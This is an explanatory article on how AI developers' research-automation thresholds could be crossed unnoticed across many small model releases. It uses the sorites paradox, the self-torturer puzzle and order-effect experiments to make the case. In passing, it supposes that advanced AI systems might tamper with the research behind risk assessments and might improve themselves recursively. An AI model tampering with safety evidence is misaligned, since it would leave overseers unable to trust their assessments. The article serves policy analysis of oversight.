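# The sorites problem in model-by-model judgments of AI research automation thresholds

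## What the thresholds say and how models are checked against them

The sorites problem in judgments about AI research automation is the possibility that a developer of AI models passes a safety threshold over a long run of releases without finding that any one release crossed it. The name comes from an ancient puzzle about heaps (*soros* is Greek for heap). Several developers have promised stronger safeguards once their models automate or speed up AI research past a stated level, but they define that level partly in vague words and mostly check it one model at a time. The problem became a serious concern in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declared that month that it had met its threshold, although in a document dated one day earlier it had judged that its newest released model had not.

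A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by the time sixteen companies agreed at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to test their models for severe risks and mitigate them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic still calls its framework voluntary, though governments have begun to regulate this area. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document in May explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

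Most of the capabilities in these frameworks are dangerous in an obvious way, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. AI research harms nobody by itself but is a concern because of what it speeds up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities, and new risks with them, could arrive faster than the company's oversight can identify and contain them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that faster AI research could lead to rapid advances in other sensitive fields, including weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) emphasizes theft, since whoever stole a model that is good at AI research could use it to build stronger ones. Anthropic also expects that AI systems at this level might do much of the research behind the risk assessments and might be capable of tampering with it, which could make the evidence unreliable.

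The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached it. In a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The thresholds are meant to show when models are approaching that point, so their usefulness depends heavily on how precisely the developers have defined them.

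A word is vague when it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man of 150 centimetres is not tall and a man of 200 centimetres is, but for some heights in between, competent speakers hesitate even when they know the man's height. "Taller than 180 centimetres" is not vague in this way, because although nobody may know whether it applies before measuring, one good measurement settles it.

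"Heap" is the classic example of a vague word. Ten thousand grains of sand piled together make a heap and one grain does not, yet nobody can point to the grain that made the difference. Philosophers have developed this into a formal paradox. In the thresholds, "substantially" is vague in the same way, while "a factor of 2" specifies a definite cutoff.

### The wording of the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or "dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates its systems only on AI research, where it thinks they are likely to be strong and the capability is easier to assess. It recognises two ways a system can reach the threshold.

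The first is replacement. Anthropic's models would have to be able to "fully substitute" for the company's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5.

Under the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate at which aggregate AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

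Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold. A doubled pace packs two such years into one, which makes 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth (and not 18-fold, as one might guess). The same arithmetic gives a general measure, the acceleration factor: the current pace of progress divided by the baseline pace. If effective scale grows by a factor *g* in a baseline year and by *G* in the current one, then

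acceleration factor = ln *G* / ln *g*.

With *g* = 9, a year of 27-fold growth gives an acceleration factor of 1.5, and a year of 81-fold growth gives a factor of 2. As Anthropic notes, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The number 2 is precise, but the quantities around it are much less so. Effective scale is only Anthropic's illustration of progress, and the policy gives "aggregate capabilities" no fixed unit. One of the two baselines is a guess about a world in which AI contributed little to AI research. The word "expect" makes the threshold even less precise, since a forecast can satisfy it, but there is a good reason to include it. Zinner points out that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind the models being tested has already taken place, and a safety decision that waits for the scores may come too late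 for the work it is meant to govern.

OpenAI's framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Its leading sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging sign is that the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

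*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI should give a criterion for "superhuman" if the word means more than the narrow superhuman performance that models already show. The objection seems fair, and it could also apply to the lagging sign. Measuring one fifth of the time between "generations" depends on what counts as a generation, and a developer that releases small updates every few weeks may not have clear generations at all.

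OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may no longer be current. On 18 August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it still linked to the company's page on the 2025 version. OpenAI had written in that version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. No successor text has come to light since, though one may exist.

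Version 3.1 of Google's framework, dated 17 April 2026, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

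| Threshold | Precise words | Vague words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacement | "entire set"; "within a factor of 5" | "fully substitute" |
| Anthropic: pace | "double"; "at least three model generations" | "significant" AI contributions; "plausible"; "substantially attributable"; "seems likely" |
| OpenAI: High | "every OpenAI researcher"; "2024 baseline" | "equivalent"; "highly performant"; "mid-career" |
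| OpenAI: Critical | "1/5th the wall-clock time" | "superhuman"; "generational"; "sustainably"; "several months" |
| Google: acceleration | none | "substantially"; "historical rates" |
| Google: automation | "any team of researchers at Google" | "fully automate"; "approximately comparable" |

The sorting is debatable in places. "Fully" would be precise if one took it at its word, so that a single task left to humans kept a model below the line, but few people would read it so strictly, and once they allow exceptions it is not clear how many. The numbers also differ more than the family resemblance between the texts suggests. Suppose that AI research sped progress up by an acceleration factor of 3 and held it there. Anthropic's doubling would be behind it, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would still be some way off. At Google the answer would depend on what counts as "substantially". (This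 treats the three measures of progress as interchangeable, which they may not be.)

The consequences of meeting a threshold vary just as much. At the High level, OpenAI requires stricter security controls. At the Critical level, it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Google recommends security levels for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, with the proviso that the whole industry must adopt level 4. It also calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before any external release or high-risk internal use.

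Anthropic does not tie a halt to its threshold. The company's own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development activity that AI systems search for problems, systematic tests of Claude's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), stronger attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but declines to commit to them unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the firm commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. Some of that work began well before November. Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a red-teaming goal, to find ways around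 its own safeguards, as complete on 6 October. Missing a crossing would therefore matter less at Anthropic than at OpenAI's Critical level, where everything is supposed to stop.

### From a new model to a published determination

A determination is a developer's formal statement that it has or has not reached a threshold. The developer first decides whether a new model needs a review. OpenAI reviews every frontier model it plans to release, but reviews an incremental update only if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" gain in capability. If OpenAI derives a model from a parent that fell below the High level, for instance by fine-tuning it (further training on a narrower set of data), the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and a later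 version only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

"Significant", "meaningful" and "material" are all vague, so a series of modest updates might each slip past the first gate. Google and Anthropic are partly protected against this because they compare new models with ones they have already assessed, not just with the previous version, so small gains can add up until they count as a large one. OpenAI doesn't specify such a comparison for its incremental updates.

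OpenAI runs automated tests and fixes in advance, for each test, a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these tests with "deep dives" such as expert testing or studies by outside evaluators. Google sets alert thresholds, which are meant to be reached before the model reaches the level itself, leaving a safety buffer. For AI research, Google may also consider how much its own work has sped up. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the models can do.

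Companies use judgment as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

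Executives have the final say. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outsiders have a smaller role, and sometimes none in the case of AI research. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5.

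A system card describes a developer's tests of a model, usually on release, and most determinations appear there. OpenAI has said it will publish its findings with each frontier model. Anthropic also publishes system cards, but it issues a separate Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models together.

### One model or the whole series

The two kinds of judgment differ in subject as well as timing. In a per-model judgment, the developer assesses one model, usually around its release, while in a whole-series judgment it assesses the rate of progress across many models. Anthropic's replacement route calls for a per-model judgment because it depends on whether a given model could do the researchers' work. Its pace route calls for a whole-series judgment because a rate of progress depends on how successive models compare and how much time passes between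 them, and testing only the newest model cannot measure that rate.

OpenAI and Google mix the two. In both frameworks, the speed-up is something that a model causes or contributes to, so the threshold seems to be about that model, but the evidence has to come from the pace of development around it. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If that is right, a reviewer could correctly conclude of each model that it did not substantially accelerate progress, even while progress as a whole accelerated a great deal.

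Anthropic's system card of 9 November 2026 covered a single model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic filed an amendment to its investor prospectus in which it based the opposite determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner concludes that both judgments can be true.

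## The argument that small steps can cross any line

A developer that relied only on per-model judgments could miss a threshold crossing. Suppose its reviewers ask whether each new model meets the threshold, and each time answer no because the model hardly differs from the last one. After enough releases, the newest model may be far past the threshold, even though no single review looked careless.

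The Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for the first version of this puzzle, in the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). To apply it to AI models, number a developer's releases from 0, which clearly did nothing to speed up AI research, to 20, which clearly sped it up by more than any threshold allows. The argument then has twenty-one premises:

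1. Release 0 is below the threshold.
2. If release 0 is below the threshold, so is release 1.
3. If release 1 is below the threshold, so is release 2.

The premises continue in this way up to

21. If release 19 is below the threshold, so is release 20.

Therefore, release 20 is below the threshold.

A shorter version replaces the twenty conditionals with one general claim. If B(*n*) means "release *n* is below the threshold", it reads:

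- B(0).
- For every *n*, if B(*n*), then B(*n* + 1).
- Therefore, for every *n*, B(*n*).

The middle line is the tolerance premise. The name comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright, who called a word tolerant if a small enough change never affects whether it applies. This version of the argument relies on mathematical induction, the rule that if a claim is true of the first number, and its being true of any number makes it true of the next, then it is true of every number. Its conclusion covers every future release.

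Both versions of the argument need a sorites series, a sequence that runs from a clear non-case to a clear case in steps that each seem too small to matter. Not every run of model releases forms such a series. If one model doubled the pace of progress by itself, an ordinary per-model judgment should be enough to detect the step.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The long version uses only one rule, *modus ponens* (from "P" and "if P, then Q", infer "Q"), twenty times. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, notes that anyone who denies the validity of such arguments has to question *modus ponens* or mathematical induction. Both seem too important to reject, since most other reasoning depends on them. The first premise is true and the conclusion is false, so at least one of the conditionals must be false, which makes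 the tolerance premise false too.

Another reason to distrust the argument is that it also works backwards. Release 20 is past the threshold. If one small step can't make the difference, release 19 is past it too, and so on down to release 0. The same reasoning therefore proves both that no release meets the threshold and that every release does.

People are reluctant to give up the tolerance premise because doing so seems to imply a sharp cutoff. If release 0 is below the line and some later release is not, then by ordinary logic there is a last release below the line, and the next one is above it. That is hard to believe for a word like "heap" or "substantially". Some philosophers think such a release exists but nobody can identify it. Others think it is a different release on each acceptable reading of the word, or that somebody has to choose one.

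### A series that grows by a tenth

When a threshold is numerical, the false conditional is easy to find. Suppose the acceleration factor starts at 1 and grows by 10% with each release, so that after *n* releases it is 1.1ⁿ. The factor is 1.95 at the seventh release and 2.14 at the eighth, so the series passes a threshold of 2 at the eighth, and the false conditional is "if the seventh release is below the threshold, so is the eighth." By release 20 the factor is 6.7.

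In this ten-per-cent series, only one of the twenty conditionals is false: "If release 7 is below the threshold, so is release 8." The seven before it are true because both halves are true, and the twelve after it count as true because their first half is false. This may be part of why the tolerance premise is so tempting. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, suggests that people may accept such a premise because it is "almost always" true, although he prefers another explanation.

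Now suppose the developer can measure the factor only to within 15 per cent either way. A true factor of 1 can then produce any reading from 0.85 to 1.15.

| Release | True factor | Lowest possible reading | Highest possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.37 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.66 | 2.24 |
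| 8 | 2.14 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| 9 | 2.36 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

A reading of 1.5 could come from release 3, 4 or 5. Two releases are confusable if some reading could come from either of them. The error makes any two releases confusable if their true values differ by a factor of up to 1.15/0.85, or about 1.35. Every release is therefore confusable with the one before it, and even with the one three places back, since 1.1³ is about 1.33. Releases four places apart differ by a factor of 1.46, so no reading could come from both.

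So release 0 can be confused with release 3, and release 3 with release 6, but nobody could confuse release 0 with release 6. Confusability is therefore intransitive, as is "not noticeably taller than". "Exactly as tall as" is transitive, because if Ann is exactly as tall as Bob and Bob is exactly as tall as Carol, then Ann is exactly as tall as Carol.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a mathematical account of such relations in 1956. He defined a semiorder, in which one item ranks above another only if their difference in its favour is more than a fixed margin, and items within that margin count as equal. The ten-per-cent series fits this definition on a logarithmic scale, where each release adds ln 1.1, about 0.095, and the margin is ln(1.15/0.85), about 0.302. Three steps stay within the margin, and a fourth exceeds it.

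Halpern traces the intransitivity to how people report what they perceive. He imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor that goes up one notch for every ten grains of sugar. If the sensor were perfectly reliable, "gives the same reading" would be transitive, and the robot could tell 9 grains from 10. But if the sensor is off by a few grains, two equally sweet cups may read one notch apart, so the sensible policy is to report any two cups within one notch as equally sweet. The robot then never reports a difference of a single grain, but does report a difference of a whole spoonful. Its reports of sameness are intransitive even though the readings are perfectly ordered.

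Even if nobody can tell release 8 from release 7, they may be on different sides of the line. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, suspect that confusing "indistinguishable" with "on the same side" explains some of the paradox's appeal. They distinguish a comparative sorites, in which someone judges pairs, from a classificatory one, in which each item gets its own verdict. If two numbers count as "the same" when they differ by no more than 0.5, then 0 is the same as 0.4, and 0.4 the same as 0.8, but 0 is not the same as 0.8, and this involves no contradiction. In a classificatory series, however, neighbours cannot always get the same verdict if the two ends get different ones.

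### Vague words and rough measurements

Vagueness and measurement error are easy to confuse because both make people hesitate over cases near a threshold. Halpern distinguishes them with two examples. People may disagree about whether an object is red partly because there is no objective standard for red, but they disagree about whether a given number of people are in a stadium only because crowd sizes are hard to estimate.

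Google's "substantially accelerating" is vague in the way "red" is, because it has no clear boundary. Anthropic's threshold of doubling the pace is more like the number of people in a crowd, which is definite but hard to judge by eye. Better measurement would leave fewer releases for which it is unclear whether the pace has doubled, but it wouldn't settle how much acceleration counts as "substantial".

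(Even a headcount needs some conventions. Halpern asks whether a pregnant woman counts as one person or two, and, if one, when exactly the answer changes once she goes into labour. A measure of "aggregate capabilities" needs a good many more.)

Even if everyone knew the exact factor and agreed on what every word meant, a developer could still make a series of releases that left people worse off than if it had stopped earlier. Each release might add only a little risk and be worth making for the good it does or the money it brings in. Better definitions or instruments would not remove this problem, because it is about what to do.

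### The self-torturer

The standard example of such a chain is the puzzle of the self-torturer, which the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990. Elson restates it in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. A woman wears a device she can never take off, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each setting sends more electric current through her body than the one before. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one setting, and she gets $10,000 each time she does. She can never turn it down. She can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, but the high settings are agonising.

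Each turn looks like a good bargain. Yet after a thousand turns she has ten million dollars and would give it all back to return to 0. Her preferences are circular. She prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers 0 to 1,000. On the standard theory of rational choice this makes her irrational, even though each preference seems ordinary.

A simple reply is that, if gains and losses add up, a thousand turns that leave her worse off overall must include at least one that left her worse off. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy offer a way to detect such losses, which Tenenbaum and Raffman describe in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. She tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. No single comparison would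 reveal the difference, but the full record gives her reason to expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. The same method would help with the ten-per-cent series, provided the measurement errors were random, because the average of many readings would eventually separate release 8 from release 7.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, not about how often she would use a certain phrase. They also think the puzzle remains even when there is nothing hidden to detect. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker then faces an identical choice every time, so if she should judge each choice by itself, she must either always smoke or never smoke. But someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits does not seem irrational.

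Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular minute of writing is necessary, but an author who always finds something better to do will never finish. They conclude that such a project creates one requirement for the whole period (write enough) and many permissions for single moments (you may write now, even if reading the newspaper would be nicer). The self-torturer also has a vague project, which is to live relatively free of pain. She may therefore stop at some point even though one more turn, considered alone, would be worth taking, and she must use that permission before the pain becomes unacceptable. On this view, a pattern of actions can be irrational even if no single action in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality".

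They support this view with an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each earlier turn, believes that his pain comes from an accident and doesn't expect further offers. He ends up in agony, but he seems to have acted reasonably at every step given what he knew. The ordinary self-torturer can see the series, so she doesn't have this excuse. Reviewers who assess each release without looking at those before and after it are in roughly the amnesiac's position, though nobody forces them to work this way.

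According to White (2017), the most common reply to Quinn is that the self-torturer should make a reasonable plan at the start about when to stop, and stick to it. Michael Bratman defends a version of this reply. He argues that if she plans to stop at setting 25 and doesn't, she has little reason to think she will keep to any later decision, and she should expect to reach the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that if she stops at 26 instead, she has more money and no noticeable increase in pain, so it is hard to see what she did wrong. A rational person knows that the last setting is unacceptable and can stop before it without a plan.

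A safety framework resembles such a plan because it fixes in advance where stronger safeguards begin. Bratman's position looks stronger here than it does for the self-torturer. Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer depends on her having full control over where she stops. A company with investors and competitors has less reason to be confident that it will stop at 2.1 if it did not stop at 2, because it will still face the same pressures from them.

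White considers both the plan-based reply and Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution incomplete. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues instead that each further turn may be better for the self-torturer than not turning, even though at some settings turning is not what she ought to do. *Do we have Vague Projects? (2016)* argues that her interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, since less pain is always better and there is no vague point at which she has avoided enough.

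Elson defends the standard theory and thinks the puzzle is an ordinary sorites in practical form. He borrows an example from Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that will guide him in the hills. One stone never makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, so he always has a reason to put off fetching the next one, and by nightfall he has built nothing. Elson then makes the case precise by supposing that a cairn takes exactly 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and there are ten hours of daylight. The shepherd should rest for two and a half hours and then start. Nobody would find this version puzzling, although the choice at each moment looks much the same as before.

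The self-torturer's case is less tidy because she has no fixed goal like a cairn; she wants more money and less pain. But Elson argues that a sorites can also arise over whether the extra pain is worth the extra money. In his precise version, each turn brings 5 units of satisfaction, while the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.9, so she should stop at ten. In real life the stopping point is vague, but he sees no more reason to believe that every turn is worth taking than that no stone ever completes a cairn.

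Elson seems right that the tolerance premise cannot support a case against ordinary rational choice, but this does not resolve the case of the smoker, whose cigarettes really are all alike. For a developer, the two views differ less in practice than in theory, because both require someone to review the releases as a series. If Elson is right, some release in a harmful chain does more harm than good, and reviewers who only consider small differences will probably miss it. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, there may be no such release.

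### How far the argument applies to releases

A developer whose only condition was an acceleration factor of 2 would be like the shepherd who needs fifteen stones. Its reviewers would not need the tolerance premise. They could measure the level each new model has reached, compare it with 2, and ignore how similar the model is to the previous one.

Measurement error would make their answer early or late, but would not postpone it forever. Suppose they declare the threshold met as soon as a reading reaches 2. In the ten-per-cent series, this could happen at release 6, whose highest possible reading is 2.04, and must happen by release 9, whose lowest possible reading is just over 2. The true crossing is at release 8, so the declaration would come at most two releases early or one release late.

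How a developer treats doubtful readings matters more. If it says "not met" only when the reading rules out a factor of 2 (a reading below 1.7), it will stop saying so by release 8 at the latest and possibly as early as release 5. If it says "met" only when the reading rules out everything below 2, it needs a reading of at least 2.3, which it might not get until release 11, when the true factor is 2.85. A developer that wants proof before it declares a crossing can therefore be three releases late even if its threshold is precise.

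The sorites becomes a real danger when reviewers keep the previous verdict unless the new model is noticeably different from its predecessor. A step of 10 per cent is seldom noticeable when the error is 15 per cent, so they are likely to say "not met" at release 8 because they said it at release 7, and they could still be saying it at release 20. The tolerance premise is still false of the models, but the reviewers' rule makes their verdicts nearly conform to it.

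OpenAI provides that a model derived from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safeguards, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump. This provision has roughly the same form as the small-steps argument. The exception would not help much in a series without jumps, but comparing each new model with release 0 would. By release 4, the new model and release 0 could no longer produce the same reading, so reviewers making this comparison would notice the growth long before the factor reached 2.

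People also naturally rely on their previous verdict. Halpern suspects that once someone has invested the "psychic energy" to decide that a pile is a heap, she will not change her mind when the pile loses one grain. He thinks this is the main reason people accept the tolerance premise, since they imagine a single question followed by one small change, and are probably right about what they would answer, but do not imagine the thousandth question in a row.

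The argument also applies to vague conditions attached to a numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's "substantially attributable". Suppose everyone accepts a measured speed-up well above a factor of 2, but the share of it that comes from automation starts at 10 per cent and rises by two percentage points with each release. After twenty releases it is 50 per cent. Few people would call 10 per cent substantial and many would call 50 per cent substantial, but it would be hard to defend drawing the line between 28 and 30 per cent.

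The number still helps. All the conditions must hold together, so if the factor is clearly below 2 and stays there, the threshold has not been crossed, however vague the other conditions are, though Anthropic's "observe or expect" weakens this somewhat. The judgment depends entirely on the vague conditions only after the factor has passed 2. Google's acceleration level has no number, so reviewers could face the sorites problem from the first noticeable speed-up.

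### Consistent and inconsistent reviewers

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov think that the classificatory sorites dissolves if one studies how people answer instead of what a heap really is. They treat a person as a system that receives an input, such as a pile of sand, and gives a response, such as "heap". A sorites requires that the person be consistent (the same input always gets the same response) and tolerant (close enough inputs get the same response), and that small steps connect two inputs that get different responses. These assumptions contradict each other, so no such person can exist.

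The first example is a consistent person, Max, who gets numbers between 0 and 1 and has to say whether each is "close to 1". If he calls a number close to 1, he also calls every larger number close to 1. His answers therefore change at some point, and anyone can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten questions locate it to within about a thousandth. In principle, the same method works on a consistent reviewer. If one asks about hypothetical models with acceleration factors between 1 and 3 and halves the interval each time, seven questions will locate the reviewer's line to within about 0.02, even if the reviewer insists that there isn't one.

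Real people are rarely so consistent, so Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov turn to Zora, who may give different answers to the same number on different occasions. She has no fixed line, but each number has a definite probability that she will call it "close to 1", and that probability rises from 0 to 1 as the numbers increase. Similarly, if a group of reviewers would never say "met" at release 0 and would always say it at release 20, the probability has to rise by 100 percentage points in twenty steps, so at least one step must add 5 points or more. Small differences between models therefore do matter, but only by changing the odds of a verdict. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov compare this to a big, rusty balance. One atom can make the balance very slightly more likely to tip, even though it seems absurd that a single atom could tip it.

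One explanation for why the paradox still feels convincing is that people who try to write a rule for "bald" or "heap" notice that they cannot justify any particular boundary over its neighbours, and wrongly conclude that no boundary is possible. If Max and his friends agree to put the line at 3/4, they can follow the rule without difficulty, even though they have no reason to prefer 3/4 to 3001/4000.

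This removes the contradiction, but it does not show that the verdicts are good. Max's line might be at a dangerous level, and two groups of reviewers like Zora might reach opposite verdicts on the same model by chance. Following a suggestion of Raffman's, Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also allow that a response may depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A reviewer who has followed the ten-per-cent series from the beginning might say "not met" at a factor of 2.14, but "met" if a model with that factor came straight after release 0. This reviewer could be consistent, always giving the same answer to the same history, but the determination would then depend on how finely the developer had divided its progress into releases, which has no bearing on how fast AI research is going.

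## Experiments on how people judge a series of small changes

To test whether a verdict depends on the cases that came before it, psychologists show people a series of cases that changes in small steps and record where their answers change. People do change their answers partway through, which they would not do if they obeyed the tolerance premise. The point where they switch often depends on the order in which they see the cases.

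### Colour series

University of Toronto Mississauga's *Out of the blue* describes an experiment that Raffman ran with the psychologists Lindsey and Brown. Subjects saw coloured patches that went from a clear blue to a clear green, and called each one blue, green or borderline. Their answers showed hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in a state once it has entered it. Someone who judges this way keeps the old label too long. The philosopher Égré reports in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series* that the point at which subjects switched labels depended on the direction of the series.

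Hysteresis, the tendency to keep giving the earlier answer, can be detected only by running the series in both directions. Suppose there are 30 patches, with the clearest blue at 1 and the clearest green at 30. A subject who starts at the blue end says "blue" up to patch 17. On the way back, she says "green" down to patch 13, so she has called patches 13 to 17 both blue and green. In the reverse effect, enhanced contrast, she switches early. She calls patches 13 to 17 green on the way out and blue on the way back, as if seeing so much of the starting colour made each patch look less like it.

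Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, looked for hysteresis in how people judged squares near the border between green and blue and between yellow and orange, but found enhanced contrast. It appeared when subjects chose between two colour names and when they said yes or no to a single name, but not when they matched colours without naming them. This suggests that the order of the squares affected what people called them more than how they looked. If the same is true of safety reviews, good measurements of each model would not be enough to keep the verdicts steady.

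It isn't clear why the two experiments gave different results. Raffman's subjects could answer "borderline", but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because an intermediate answer should make it easier to give up "blue" early. That would favour enhanced contrast, and she found the opposite. She has since reported both patterns in ordinary speakers' use of vague words, so neither seems to hold generally.

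For the ten-per-cent series, hysteresis would mean that reviewers first say "met" after release 8, and enhanced contrast would mean that they say it before. Both effects are much milder than never switching. Subjects in the colour experiments do not seem to keep their previous answer just because the next patch looks the same. They know what green looks like, so they can judge a patch without relying on its neighbour.

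The question people are asked may matter as much as the order of the cases. Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, considers a series of 50 patches from red to orange. She argues that two neighbouring patches both look red to someone who judges them as a pair, but that the same person may put them in different categories when judging them singly. If she is right, reviewers should judge each model on its own instead of asking whether it differs from the previous one.

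### Estimates that rise slowly

The four experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) resemble an audit more closely than the colour experiments do, because a sequence of colours has no correct switching point and nobody gains by calling a patch blue. Their design is the most relevant of those covered here, but later events have made them the least trustworthy.

Participants saw photographs of jars of pennies, each with someone's estimate of the amount inside. In each of 16 rounds they either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. The jars always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw the same estimates,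 which stayed at about $14, for the remaining rounds.

The gradual version is a sorites series with a precise cutoff. The third estimate was 8 per cent too high and the fourth 12 per cent too high, so the fourth was the first that a perfectly informed participant would have refused to sign. Gino and Bazerman reported these approval rates for the $14 estimates:

| Study | Participants | Payment for approvers | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
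|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for approving | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | More for approving | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | More for approving | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In the first two studies, people were paid to approve estimates, so some may have signed ones they knew were false. An approver who signed received 4 per cent of the estimate, or 56 cents for an estimate of $14. One time in ten, the computer checked the jar and took $5 if the estimate was too far off. The average loss from signing a false estimate was therefore 50 cents, so someone who did it knowingly would roughly break even. Gino and Bazerman designed this conflict of interest to resemble that of auditors, whose clients pay them. They designed the last two studies to separate people who failed to notice a false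 estimate from people who noticed and ignored it. Without a reward for approving, fewer people signed, but a gap of about 15 percentage points remained between the groups.

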